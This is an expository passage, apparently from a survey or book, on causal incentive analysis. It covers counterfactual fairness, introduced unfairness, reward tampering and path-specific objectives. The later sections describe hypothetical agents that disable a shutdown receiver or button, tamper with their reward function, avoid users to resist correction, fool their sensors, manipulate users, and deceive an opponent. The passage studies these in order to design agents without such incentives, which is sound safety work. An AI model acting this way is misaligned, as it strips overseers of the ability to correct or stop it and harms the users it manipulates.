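The other half of the proof has to show that if some optimal policy is fair, A has no response incentive. This is harder because counterfactual fairness compares probabilities, so a randomized policy can be fair and still respond to A. Suppose that approving and rejecting a loan are equally profitable, and a bank flips a coin. It approves applicants from group 0 on heads and from group 1 on tails. Everyone has a 50 percent chance of approval, so the policy is fair, but for any coin flip, changing the applicant's group would reverse the decision.

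The bank can replace this policy with one that doesn't respond to group:

1. List the decisions that the old policy might make for each applicant. Because the old policy was fair, the list would be the same if the applicant belonged to the other group.
2. Always make the decision that comes first alphabetically on the list. The bank loses nothing by this, because an optimal policy randomizes only between decisions that are equally good.

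The new policy is optimal and makes the same decision whichever group the applicant belongs to, so there is no response incentive.

### Predicting grades

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a university that predicts applicants' grades to decide whom to admit. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The predictor observes gender and high school, and its utility is its accuracy.

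Gender doesn't help predict the grade, so its link is removed from the reduced graph. High school does help, so the path from race through high school to the predicted grade remains. The predictor can therefore have an incentive to be counterfactually unfair with respect to race but not gender.

The earlier school equations show how large the effect could be. Let A be race, Q = 2A + u the resources of the student's high school, and Y = Q + v the grade. Suppose the two groups are the same size, u averages 1, v averages 0, and both have a variance of 1. The most accurate prediction is Q, so a student with the same u would get a prediction 2 points higher in group 1 than in group 0.

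Everitt and colleagues suggest that the university stop giving the predictor the applicant's high school. No causal chain then leads from race to the prediction, so the predictor can't be counterfactually unfair by race. But it also has no useful information left, so its best policy is to predict the average grade, 2, for everyone, and its average squared error rises from 1 to 3.

Much of that loss is avoidable. A designer who knows the equations and each applicant's race could instead give the predictor only Q − 2A, which equals u. The best prediction is then u + 1, which is fair and has an average squared error of 2. The graphical test would not reveal this option, because arrows still run from race and high school to the adjusted input. The effects along those arrows cancel only because of the particular numbers in the equations.

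### Why value of information gives a different answer

In this example, value of information is wrong about counterfactual fairness in both directions.

| What the predictor observes | Does race have value of information? | Does race have a response incentive? | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school and gender | No | Yes | 1 |
| Gender only | Yes | No | 3 |

When the predictor has the student's high school as an input, adding race would not improve the prediction, because race affects grades only through the school. Every optimal prediction is still unfair. When the high school is not an input, adding race would reduce the error from 3 to 2, but the predictor has no information about race, so its predictions are fair.

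Value of information is still a useful warning in the second case because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, a predictor might gain access to race through unexpected correlations with its other inputs. For example, if the university later added home addresses to the application data, the predictor would probably use them as a substitute for race.

The response incentive doesn't distinguish between the two Berkeley universities. Gender affects department choice, and both universities need department choice to achieve their aims, so gender can have a response incentive at both. A woman who would have applied to a less competitive department as a man has a lower chance of admission at both. The theorem therefore doesn't replace the 2019 proposal, because value of information shows whether a university has a use for an applicant's gender, while the response incentive shows whether gender affects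 its decisions.

Carey and colleagues (2020) suggested combining the two, counting a system as having an incentive to be unfair only if the attribute has both. In their example, a program predicts car accidents from a driver's marital status and address. Age affects accidents, but the program doesn't observe it or anything it affects. Marital status is irrelevant. Race affects where people live, which affects how many accidents are recorded but not how many happen.

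| Attribute | Value of information | Response incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Possible | Ruled out |
| Marital status | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Race | Ruled out | Possible |

No attribute has both, so under the combined criterion the program has no incentive to be unfair. This seems too lenient. The program rates people as riskier because of their neighborhood's record-keeping, and race affects which neighborhood they live in. Kusner and colleagues described the same problem with arrest records. The combined criterion is more plausible if one thinks address is a legitimate reason to predict more accidents, but the incentive approach was supposed to make that kind of judgment unnecessary.

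### Responding to a shutdown command

A response incentive on race or gender is a cause for concern, but safety researchers want AI systems to have a response incentive on a shutdown command. Carey draws this parallel in his thesis. Fairness researchers specify that a sensitive attribute should not affect a decision, or at least not along certain paths, whereas human control of an AI system presumably means that a person's instructions do affect what it does.

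Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for a delivery and 0 for stopping. A shutdown command doesn't change these points, so observing it doesn't help the robot earn more. The test rules out a response incentive, and the robot does best by carrying on. If the designer subtracts 20 points for continuing after a command, the robot gets −10 for continuing and 0 for stopping, so every optimal policy stops when told to.

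But a response incentive isn't enough for safety. The same robot would get 10 points if it could disable its receiver before the command arrived and then finish the delivery. The definition also requires only that the command make *some* difference to the decision, so a robot that sped up when told to stop would satisfy it. Everitt and colleagues note that the graphical test can't determine whether an agent responds appropriately. This limitation matters less for fairness, because counterfactual fairness rules out any effect of the attribute on the probability of a decision, whatever its direction.

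For shutdown, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, therefore state more specific conditions:

- **Obedience:** the system shuts down if the overseer tells it to.
- **Vigilance:** the overseer gives the command whenever, judging by what she observes, she would expect shutting down to be better than letting the system continue.
- **Caution:** shutting down does no harm on average. An autopilot that switched itself off in midair would fail this condition.

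Vigilance in the overseer, and obedience and caution in the system, together guarantee that the system does no harm on average. If continuing looks worse than shutting down, the overseer gives the command and the system stops. The expected result is therefore never worse than shutting down, which caution makes harmless. The guarantee also depends on the overseer, and a system that hides evidence from her could leave her unable to tell when to stop it.

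### What the theorem adds to the 2017 lemma

Kusner and colleagues' lemma guarantees that a predictor is counterfactually fair if the attribute affects none of its inputs. This holds for every predictor with those inputs, even a badly trained one. The lemma does not apply to race or gender in the grade example, because race affects one input and gender is itself an input. Under the theorem, every optimal predictor may have to be counterfactually unfair with respect to race, but an optimal predictor can ignore gender.

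The graphical test for response incentives is in effect the lemma applied to the reduced graph. A developer can therefore draw the graph, remove the inputs that are useless for the objective, and check whether the attribute still affects any that remain. If it doesn't, the lemma guarantees fairness, and in theory removing the inputs doesn't reduce accuracy. If the attribute does affect a remaining input, the developer knows before training that aiming for accuracy may produce unfair predictions, and that more data or a better algorithm won't necessarily help.

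According to Carey and colleagues (2020), the main advantage of the incentive approach is that it can assess a whole training procedure, whereas an ordinary audit measures the fairness of one finished model. The approach also extends to other definitions of fairness, because one can ask whether every optimal policy violates a given definition.

If an attribute has no response incentive, the theorem guarantees only that at least one optimal policy is counterfactually fair. Other optimal policies may not be. For example, a lender that is indifferent between two applicants could break the tie by gender without losing any money. Real predictors also aren't optimal. A model trained on a few hundred students might find a chance correlation between gender and grades and use it. Removing the useless inputs avoids both problems if the remaining inputs aren't affected by the attribute. Everitt and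 colleagues (2019) call the assumption of perfect rationality "almost always unrealistic", but defend it as a limit that more capable systems approach.

Like the lemma, the theorem depends on the direction of the arrows. The reversed graph, in which school resources determine group membership, fits the same data but would show no response incentive on group membership. Everitt and colleagues (2021) give an abstract example of this mistake.

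The theorem treats every effect of the attribute as unfair, including effects that a path-specific definition would permit. Both the 2020 and 2021 papers leave a path-specific version to future work. A response incentive also does not show whether the predictor adds any unfairness. In the grade example, race already affects the grades, and an accurate predictor only reproduces that effect. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues studied when training makes that effect larger.

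## How a model can add unfairness that its labels lack

A predictor that always matched its labels would show the same gap between groups as the labels do. Real predictors make mistakes because their inputs rarely determine the outcome completely. These mistakes can widen the gap even if the predictor is the best possible for its inputs and objective. In 2022 Ashurst and colleagues worked out when this can happen. Their paper applies the theory of agent incentives, a tool from safety research, to a fairness question. Its co-authors Carey and Everitt had developed that theory, and Chiappa, another co-author, had worked on path-specific fairness.

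### Introduced total variation

For a label or a prediction V, the gap between two groups is the difference between their averages:

gap(V) = E[V | A = 1] − E[V | A = 0]

This is the same gap that Zhang and Bareinboim divided into direct, indirect and spurious parts. Introduced total variation measures how much larger the gap is in the predictions Ŷ than in the labels Y:

introduced total variation = |gap(Ŷ)| − |gap(Y)|

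A positive result means the model widened the gap, and a negative result means it narrowed the gap. The formula ignores the direction of the gaps, so a model that reversed a gap without changing its size would score zero.

Ashurst and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test. The model's only input is whether an applicant's degree is in math or statistics. Among applicants, 80 percent of men and 20 percent of women have a math degree. Math graduates pass 51 percent of the time and statistics graduates 49 percent.

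| | Math | Statistics | Average for men | Average for women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual pass rate | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.012 |
| Best prediction, squared error | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.012 |
| Best prediction, zero-one loss | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Under squared error, the best prediction is the probability of passing, so the model reproduces the gap without adding to it. Zero-one loss counts each prediction as right or wrong, so the best prediction is whichever result is more likely. The model then predicts that every math graduate will pass and every statistics graduate will fail, which adds 0.588 to the gap. If equal numbers of men and women apply, its predictions are right 51 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for predicting that everyone will pass.

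Equalized odds prevents this. The algorithm in the earlier reoffending example satisfies it and flags 50 percent of the first group and 32 percent of the second, a gap of 18 points, compared with 30 in the labels. With yes-or-no labels, the gap in such an algorithm's predictions equals the gap in the labels multiplied by the difference between the rates at which it flags people who will reoffend and people who won't. That difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 here and can't be more than 1, so the algorithm can't widen the gap. By contrast, an algorithm can't narrow the gap if it satisfies a strict form of predictive parity that also covers the people it doesn't flag.

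Ashurst and colleagues generalize both results in an appendix using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable tells you about another. The mutual information between predictions and group membership, minus that between labels and group membership, equals the violation of equalized odds minus the violation of predictive parity.

### Earlier work on amplified gaps

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, had already defined "disparity amplification", which compares the gap in a model's predictions with the gap in the outcome it is supposed to predict. The label for a reoffending model might be whether police arrested someone again, while the court wants to know whether the person committed another crime. Suppose police arrest members of the first group more readily, so that the gap in arrests is 30 points but the real gap in reoffending is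 15. The algorithm above, with a gap of 18 points, narrows the gap in the labels but amplifies the real one. This standard is better if the labels are biased, but usually nobody can measure the real gap. Yeom and Tschantz also proved that equalized odds prevents amplification if the labels are accurate, whereas a model can satisfy predictive parity and still have almost the largest possible gap.

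In 2017 Zhao and colleagues reported that a system for labeling photographs amplified the associations between gender and objects in its training data. In *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), Wang and Russakovsky noticed that the system labeled 75.6 percent of the images as showing men, when the true figure was 71.2 percent. They moved the cutoff so that the percentages matched, and the measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' proposed remedy, constraining the predictions, reduced it only to 0.021. Cutoffs can therefore matter a great deal in real systems, as they do in the hiring example.

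### When the best predictor widens the gap

Ashurst and colleagues treat the predictor as an agent in a causal influence diagram. Its decision is the prediction, and its utility is the negative loss. They look for graphs in which every optimal predictor could widen the gap.

If any loss function is allowed, a model can add unfairness that its labels lack exactly when an open path connects the sensitive attribute to an input that is useful for the prediction. One direction of the proof starts, like the one for response incentives, from an optimal predictor that uses only the useful inputs. If none of them is related to the attribute, that predictor gives both groups the same average prediction. The other direction constructs a model with a widened gap between the groups for every graph that has an open path of this kind.

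A response incentive requires a chain of arrows from the attribute to the decision, but a model can add unfairness when the two are only correlated. In the two-region school example, region affects both group membership and school resources. A predictor that uses only region has no response incentive on group membership, because membership doesn't affect region. It can still widen the gap between the groups if it turns small regional differences into yes-or-no predictions.

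The conditions are stricter for loss functions such as squared error, for which the best prediction is the average label given the inputs. An optimal predictor can then be forced to widen the gap only if two further things are true: the attribute is not among its inputs, and the attribute could have value of information, meaning that seeing it could improve the predictions. The proof compares the average prediction and the average label for a group a:

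E[Ŷ | a] = E[ E[Y | inputs] | a ] = E[ E[Y | inputs, a] | a ] = E[Y | a]

The middle step adds the attribute a to the inputs. This changes nothing if a is already an input, or if it doesn't help predict Y once the inputs are known. In either case each group's average prediction equals its average label, so the gaps between groups are the same in the predictions as in the labels. In the hiring example, gender affects the test result only through the degree, which is an input, so training with squared error adds no unfairness.

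The idea of studying optimal predictors, and of discarding useless inputs first, comes from work on influence diagrams. Everitt and colleagues proved the value of information condition complete in 2021, and Ashurst and colleagues adapted their construction for response incentives to build the models with widened gaps. Standard results about d-separation weren't enough, because they let the analyst freely choose how each variable behaves, whereas the loss function determines what an optimal predictor does. The results in this part of the paper would also hold for graphs whose arrows don't represent causes.

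A developer can use the test before building a system, or an auditor can apply it to a company's secret model. Like the other incentive tests, it can rule out an incentive but can't confirm one. To see how often an incentive arises, Ashurst and colleagues generated random graphs with six variables and gave the variables random probabilities. Of 1,000 models that met the general condition, the gap widened by more than 0.01 in 20 percent under zero-one loss. Of another 1,000 that met the stricter conditions, it did so in 16 percent under a loss like squared error. The effect evidently occurs in more than a few contrived examples, though we can't infer from random graphs how common it is in real systems.

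### Who gains and loses when the model sees gender

A model trained with squared error can still widen the gap between groups. Ashurst and colleagues adapt an example from Chiappa and William Isaac in which a model predicts whether students will pass the final test of a music course. Half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude. In both groups, 95 percent of high-aptitude students and 5 percent of low-aptitude students pass the final test, so the labels have no gap. The model sees only the result of an initial test that is biased against women. All high-aptitude men pass the initial test, but only 90 percent of high-aptitude women do. Among low-aptitude students, 5 percent of each gender pass it.

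| Predicted chance of passing the final test | Model sees the initial test | Model also sees gender |
|---|---|---|
| Men who passed the initial test | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Women who passed the initial test | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Men who failed the initial test | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Women who failed the initial test | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Average for men | 0.520 | 0.500 |
| Average for women | 0.480 | 0.500 |

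A model that doesn't know a student's gender has to treat a failed initial test the same way for everyone, although some women who failed are capable and none of the men are. Adding gender corrects this and closes the 0.04 gap. (The published table gives 0.01 for men who failed, but the example's assumptions imply 0.05.) Kusner and colleagues' red-car example works the same way, but it relies on linear equations, which this result doesn't need.

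The prediction for women who passed the initial test drops slightly, because low aptitude is more common among them than among men who passed. Ashurst and colleagues note that a high-aptitude woman who passed may find this unfair. The prediction for men who failed drops more, by 0.045, but it becomes more accurate because all of them have low aptitude.

The improvement disappears if the school accepts everyone with a prediction above 0.5. It would then accept exactly the students who passed the initial test, whether or not gender is an input to the model, and the gap would be 0.05. The school could keep the gap closed by accepting each student with a probability equal to the prediction, but admission would then depend partly on chance. The problem doesn't arise when the decision is a quantity, such as how much to pay an insurance customer.

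### Adding the attribute or withholding inputs

Everitt and colleagues gave advice that looks like the opposite. They suggested withholding the applicant's high school from the model to stop race from affecting predicted grades. Applying both approaches to the music test shows how their goals differ.

| What the model sees | Added gap | Does gender affect the predictions? | Average squared error |
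|---|---|---|---|
| Initial test | 0.04 | Yes | 0.086 |
| Initial test and gender | 0 | Yes | 0.085 |
| Neither | 0 | No | 0.25 |

Adding gender makes the predictions slightly more accurate and removes the added gap, but they remain counterfactually unfair. Withholding the initial test makes the predictions counterfactually fair but useless, because the model predicts 0.5 for every student.

In the grade example, the labels have a gap of 2 points. A model that sees the high school reproduces that gap exactly, so its introduced total variation is zero. Withholding the high school removes the gap from the predictions. The choice between the two recommendations depends largely on whether the gap in the labels is acceptable. If it is, the aim is to avoid widening it, which adding the attribute achieves under squared error. If the gap reflects an injustice, a model that reproduces it is still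 a problem. The law may also prevent developers from using the attribute.

### An unfair effect on a fair-looking path

Unfair labels can cause a subtler problem. Suppose a model learns to imitate human reviewers' résumé scores, with the applicant's degree as its only input. The reviewers give 5 points for a degree in either math or statistics, then add a point for men and subtract one for women. Equal numbers of men and women apply. Men make up 80 percent of the mathematicians, and women make up 80 percent of the statisticians.

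Under squared error, the best score for a math degree is the average that reviewers gave to mathematicians, 5 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 5.6. For statistics it is 4.4. The model scores statistics lower because more women study it, although the reviewers had no preference between the degrees.

An auditor who considers degree a legitimate criterion might label the path from gender through degree to the score as fair, as Pearl did with department choice at Berkeley. Ashurst and colleagues propose comparing the effect along that path with the effect along the corresponding path to the labels. They call the difference the path-specific introduced effect:

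|effect on Ŷ along the chosen paths| − |effect on Y along the chosen paths|

Women are 60 percentage points less likely than men to have a math degree, and the model scores people with that degree 1.2 points higher. The effect of gender on the model's scores through degree is therefore 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. Gender has no effect on the reviewers' scores through degree, so the introduced effect is 0.72.

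Introduced total variation would not detect this. The gap is 2 points in the reviewers' scores and 0.72 in the model's, so the model appears to reduce unfairness by 1.28 points. Adding gender as an input would remove the penalty on statistics, but the model would then copy the reviewers' discrimination exactly, and the gap would return to 2 points. The advice to add the attribute is safe only when the labels are fair.

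The penalty can appear even with fair labels. If the extra points reflected coding experience, which the job requires and more men have, the model would still mark down every applicant with a statistics degree. A woman with that degree who codes well would lose points because many of her classmates can't code.

An auditor judging whether a path in a trained model is fair therefore has to check both whether the variable on it is a reasonable criterion and whether training has made that variable a stand-in for the sensitive attribute. Kilbertus and colleagues had objected to decisions based on proxies but hadn't explained how to recognize one. An amplified effect is one sign of a proxy, but measuring it usually requires the causal graph and sometimes the equations. Introduced total variation is easier to measure because it requires only data on groups, labels and predictions.

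The same problem affects methods that remove unfair effects during training. If Nabi and Shpitser's constraint prevented the résumé model from using gender directly, the best remaining model would give the scores 5.6 and 4.4, moving part of the forbidden effect onto the permitted path. Chiappa's method first learns how gender and degree each affect the score, then corrects for gender, so it would score the degrees equally in this example. Ashurst and colleagues warn that methods like Chiappa's might still carry some risk.

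### Dividing the effect of a cutoff by causal path

Two years later, Plecko and Bareinboim studied the same effect of cutoffs in an example with almost the same numbers. A company used to hire 49 percent of female applicants and 51 percent of male applicants. It trains a model on these records and hires everyone whose predicted chance of being hired is at least 50 percent. It now hires every male applicant and no female applicants, so the gap in hiring rates grows from 2 to 100 percentage points.

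They define the margin complement as the change that the cutoff makes to a person's score S:

M = (1 if S is at or above the cutoff, otherwise 0) − S

It is 0.49 for each man and −0.49 for each woman, which accounts for the extra 98 points. The main theorem divides the score's contribution and the cutoff's contribution each into direct, indirect and spurious effects.

Their earlier example with PhDs, in which the direct and indirect effects each made up half of a 20-point gap, shows why the division matters. A man's predicted chance is 70 percent with a PhD and 20 percent without one, and a woman's is 60 percent with a PhD and 10 percent without one. With a cutoff of 50 percent, the company hires exactly the people with PhDs, who are 70 percent of the men and 50 percent of the women. The gap is still 20 points, so introduced total variation is zero, but the direct effect is gone and the indirect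 effect has doubled. Plecko and Bareinboim calculate that the cutoff amplifies both effects, but their formula fits a qualification that varies continuously, and an applicant either has a PhD or doesn't.

They also prove that before any cutoff is applied, the best prediction under squared error has the same direct, indirect and spurious effects as the real outcome. This agrees with the result of Ashurst and colleagues and extends it to each type of path. The proof assumes that the sensitive attribute is one of the model's inputs, so the main theorem doesn't cover the résumé model, where the problem comes from a missing input. An appendix adds a third term for scores that fall short of the best possible prediction.

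On the COMPAS data, Plecko and Bareinboim found a direct effect of race on the tool's score but no statistically detectable direct effect on actual reoffending. A cutoff at 50 percent contributed to the gap along every path. As with Nabi and Shpitser's estimate, the direct effect on the score may come from inputs that the graph leaves out. Plecko and Bareinboim also simulated a hospital that reserves its most intensive care for the half of patients at highest risk. The direct effect of race put Black patients at a disadvantage, and the cutoff increased that disadvantage, mostly for a small number of patients. The indirect and spurious effects favored Black patients.

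They conclude that regulators who accept an effect as a business necessity should also decide whether a cutoff may amplify it. Under what they call weak business necessity, the company may pass on a real-world difference but may not add to it. Under strong business necessity, the cutoff may change the difference by any amount. An auditor using the weak standard would reject the PhD cutoff even if degrees are a legitimate criterion, because the cutoff doubles their effect.

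The May 2024 preprint by Plecko and Bareinboim doesn't cite the 2022 paper, though the two papers use nearly identical examples. The version published at NeurIPS later that year adds references, including more work on how scores become decisions, but still doesn't cite the 2022 paper.

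## Reward tampering, manipulation and path-specific objectives

Nabi and Shpitser train predictors in which a sensitive attribute has almost no effect along the causal paths they label unfair. Safety researchers apply the same idea to AI agents. They want an agent's actions to earn reward along some paths, such as completing its task, but not along others, such as manipulating its users or altering the program that issues the reward.

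### Two paths to reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the reward function usually scores the agent using data from its sensors, and people may correct the program when they notice mistakes. Reward tampering means gaining reward by changing this process instead of doing the intended task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of some versions of Super Mario, in which a particular sequence of moves lets the player run arbitrary code. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score. Exploiting a badly written reward function without changing it isn't tampering, and the paper's remedies don't address it.

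They add the reward function to a causal influence diagram as a node that can change over time. An action then affects later reward along two paths:

action → state of the world → reward

action → reward function → reward

People usually benefit from the state of the world, so they want the agent to increase its reward only by changing that state. Because the agent's actions can also affect its reward through the reward function, the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on that function.

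In their example game, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it gets

reward = (diamond weight × diamonds in the area) + (rock weight × rocks in the area)

The designers want diamonds, so the reward weights should be +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but by mistake they start out reversed. If the agent passes the square where the user stands, the user corrects the weights. Two other squares each flip the sign of one weight when the agent steps on them. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, the agent gets a reward of 0 under both the correct and the mistaken weights, but it would get 2 if both weights were +1. The best policy for an ordinary agent is therefore to set both weights to +1 and collect everything.

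| How the agent chooses its actions | What it does in the game | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward it will receive | Sets both weights to +1 and collects everything | Tampers |
| Judges plans by its current reward function and foresees updates | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Resists correction |
| Judges plans by its current reward function and ignores future updates | Passes the user and then collects diamonds | Doesn't protect its reward function or plan for updates |
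| Uses the reward function it would have had under a safe policy | Collects diamonds | Can ignore real corrections |
| Treats the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed goal | Visits the user first and then collects diamonds | Relies on the designer's assumptions about how people give corrections |

### Judging plans by the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 that an agent should use its current reward function to judge the future states it considers. At step k, the agent adds up R(S_t; Θ_k) over future times t, where S_t is the state at time t and Θ_k is the reward function at step k. An ordinary agent uses Θ_t, the reward function at time t, so it can gain by changing that function. Under Schmidhuber's rule, changing the function later doesn't improve a plan's score.

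But the agent's later actions will follow the later reward function, so after a correction it might push the rocks it has collected back out of the goal area. An agent that foresees this avoids the user to prevent the correction. In the diagram, this incentive is a path from the action through the next reward function to the agent's next action, and from there to the state that the current function scores.

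Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong designed agents that people can safely interrupt because the agents plan as if no interruption will change their later behavior. In the same way, an agent can plan as if its current reward function will govern all its future actions. This removes the path through its next action, so the agent has no reason to prevent corrections or to make its own. The better version depends on whether designers worry more about accidental damage to the reward function or about an agent that won't let them change it.

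The diagram also shows what these claims assume, for example that nothing outside the agent reacts to its reward function. If other agents could read the function, the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate.

### Using the reward that would have been issued without the agent's influence

An agent could instead optimize the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. In the game, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent works out that the user would then have corrected the weights, so it collects diamonds. It gains nothing by flipping the real weights, because its objective doesn't depend on them. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only for answers that nobody reads, uses the same approach.

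The drawback is that the safe policy may never produce the situations that people learn from. Suppose the user sees the agent break a diamond and changes the reward function to penalize rough handling. Under the safe policy, the agent would never have touched a diamond, so the user would have had no reason to make this change, and the agent may disregard it. The agent must also be able to predict how people would have updated the reward function under the safe policy.

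Direct learning avoids this prediction. The agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact about the world and the user's corrections as evidence about it. The agent can't change that fact, but it may still have an incentive to gather more evidence, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to do so. The designer also has to specify how people's corrections relate to what they want. If the designer gets this relationship wrong, the agent may dismiss a real correction as uninformative.

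None of this prevents the agent from giving its sensors false input. In another version of the game, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. One remedy is to reward the agent for what it believes about the world instead of what the camera shows, because an agent that has taped up a picture can still know that the goal area is empty. This requires a reward function that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and observations that sometimes show the true state of the world.

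Everitt and colleagues support these remedies with diagrams and pseudocode, and leave experiments for later. Their arguments hold however capable the agent is, but only if the diagrams are correct. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) recommends their methods for language systems that might manipulate human raters into giving positive feedback. It also notes that nobody had yet studied how to measure or reduce manipulation by such systems specifically.

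### Delicate states

A reward function is one example of something an agent shouldn't use as a means to an end. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call such a part of the world a delicate state. It has two properties:

- **Subtle:** it is hard to write down a reward for it.
- **Manipulable:** deliberate influence on it can easily cause harm.

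People's political beliefs are an example. Even if a company could rank its users' beliefs from best to worst, rewarding a recommender for instilling the best ones might be unethical. In other cases the law forbids the reward, as with deliberately moving an asset's price. A reward function is subtle because an agent that changes it can remove the penalty for changing it.

Removing an agent's incentive to influence a delicate state makes the agent safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to cause harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet.

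### The objective

A path-specific objective counts only the effect of an action on reward along permitted causal paths. Let a be the action the agent is considering, ā a default action, U the total reward and Z the delicate state. The objective is

E[U(a, Z(ā))] − E[U(ā)]

Here U(a, Z(ā)) is the reward if the agent did a but the delicate state evolved as it would have under ā. The formula is the one fairness researchers use for a direct effect, with the delicate state as the mediator. The last term is the same for every action, so the agent maximizes the first term.

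In the earlier recommender example, angry posts polarize the user and get 8 clicks, while calm posts get 5. If calm posts are the default, the path-specific objective is calculated as if the user's opinions were mild. Angry posts would then get only 4 clicks, so their effect is 4 − 5 = −1, and the agent shows calm posts.

If angry posts were the default, the objective would be calculated as if the user's opinions were polarized, with angry posts getting 8 clicks and calm ones 2. The agent would then show angry posts and polarize the user, even though it had no incentive to polarize them. The default therefore has to come from a policy people trust. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose a baseline, and show that earlier safety proposals implicitly used one.

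| Baseline | Assumption about the delicate state | When it is suitable | Earlier proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | It evolves as it would under a default policy | Designers can simulate the whole system | Counterfactual reward functions, decoupled approval |
| State | It follows a known natural trend | Designers know how it usually changes | |
| Fixed | It stays as it is now | It changes little | Current reward functions, predicted clicks |

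Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed decoupled approval in 2020. In this method, the agent gets feedback on a different action from the one it takes, so the action can't influence its own feedback.

As in the college admissions example, experiments can't determine these effects over several steps, because permitted and forbidden paths share part of their route, but a simulator can compute them. Farquhar and colleagues add that even an inaccurate estimate of the baseline removes the incentive to control the delicate state, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action.

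### Taylor's shutdown button

The general idea is older than any of these diagrams. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalized a suggestion by Chris Olah, that an AI should choose an action A to maximize U(C) while ignoring its effect through B. For instance, C could be the AI's reward and B the source code that issues it. The score of a distribution over actions d′, given the AI's actual distribution d, is

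v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], with A drawn from d, A′ from d′, B from P(B | do(A)) and C from P(C | do(A′), do(B))

The AI's distribution d is optimal if no d′ scores higher than d. In the 2022 paper's terms, the baseline is the AI's own policy.

Taylor illustrates this with a factory AI that has a shutdown button, where B is whether somebody presses it.

| Action | Does the button get pressed? | Utility if not pressed | Utility if pressed |
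|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary agent would destroy the button and get a utility of 9. With Taylor's objective, no single action is optimal. For example, if the AI always made 10 paperclips, people would press the button, and with the button pressed, shutting down would have been better. The only solution is to shut down or make 10 paperclips with equal probability. The AI then has no reason to destroy the button, but its real utility is always 0, because it shuts down when nobody presses the button and makes paperclips when somebody does.

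A commenter on the post pointed out another problem. Suppose a coin flip decides whether somebody will press the button, and the AI sees the result. It should use this information to prepare for the shutdown, but it ignores the result because the formula draws B separately from the flip it saw. Farquhar and colleagues' counterfactual avoids this because it is based on how the delicate state would have evolved in the same situation, with the same coin flip.

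### Barging and recommending

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in a small game where an agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person is blocking the shorter route, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | 1 point, game ends | 1 point, game ends |
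| Short way | Nothing happens | 10 points, game ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, 0 points | 0 points |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and gets 10 points. The path-specific agent, using a fixed baseline, assumes the person will stay on the path. Under that assumption barging gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way and gets 1 point. If we subtract 11 points for barging to represent what the designers want, the ordinary agent scores −1 and the path-specific agent still scores 1.

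If the person is already in the river, the path-specific agent takes the short way. When the researchers made it act at random 10 percent of the time, it sometimes barged by accident and then took the short way, averaging 1.43 points, or 0.9 with the penalty. The researchers consider this adaptability desirable in many cases. It also means the objective gives an agent no reason to repair the damage, such as by helping the person out of the river.

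Their other experiment used a recommender simulation that David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike had built to study how such systems change their users. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and the recommender earns a point per click. Users who click become more loyal, and users become more interested in whatever they are shown. Twenty copies of the recommender learn at once, and every ten steps the best replace the worst, which rewards copies for making their users more predictable. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought it was fine to earn loyalty through good service.

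All three baselines slowed the drift in preferences. The policy baseline, which was based on a hypothetical recommender that chose articles at random, did slightly better than the others. Accuracy hardly fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer.

Preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the real recommender chose articles at random. Users in this simulation come to like what they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topics. Removing the reward for changing people's preferences doesn't stop the agent from changing them as a side effect. The simulation assumes that tastes shift this way, so it can't be used to estimate how quickly real tastes would drift, but it does show that the method can fail to protect people even when the causal graph is known exactly.

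Side effects can also be systematic, for example when the posts a user already likes best are polarizing. Farquhar and colleagues cite *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) for the general problem that an agent may influence a variable in a consistent direction without having an incentive to control it.

### Losing good influence along with bad

A path-specific objective blocks every use of a forbidden path, including harmless ones. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested such objectives in two small games. In the first, a defender is strong 90 percent of the time and an attacker wants to attack only a weak one. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for its preferred action, which is to defend when strong and retreat when weak. A weak defender does best by pretending to be strong, which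 gives it 2 points, because an honest retreat would provoke an attack and give it only 1. When the researchers trained the defender without influence on the attacker's decision, it could gain only the 1 point for its preferred action, so it learned to be honest.

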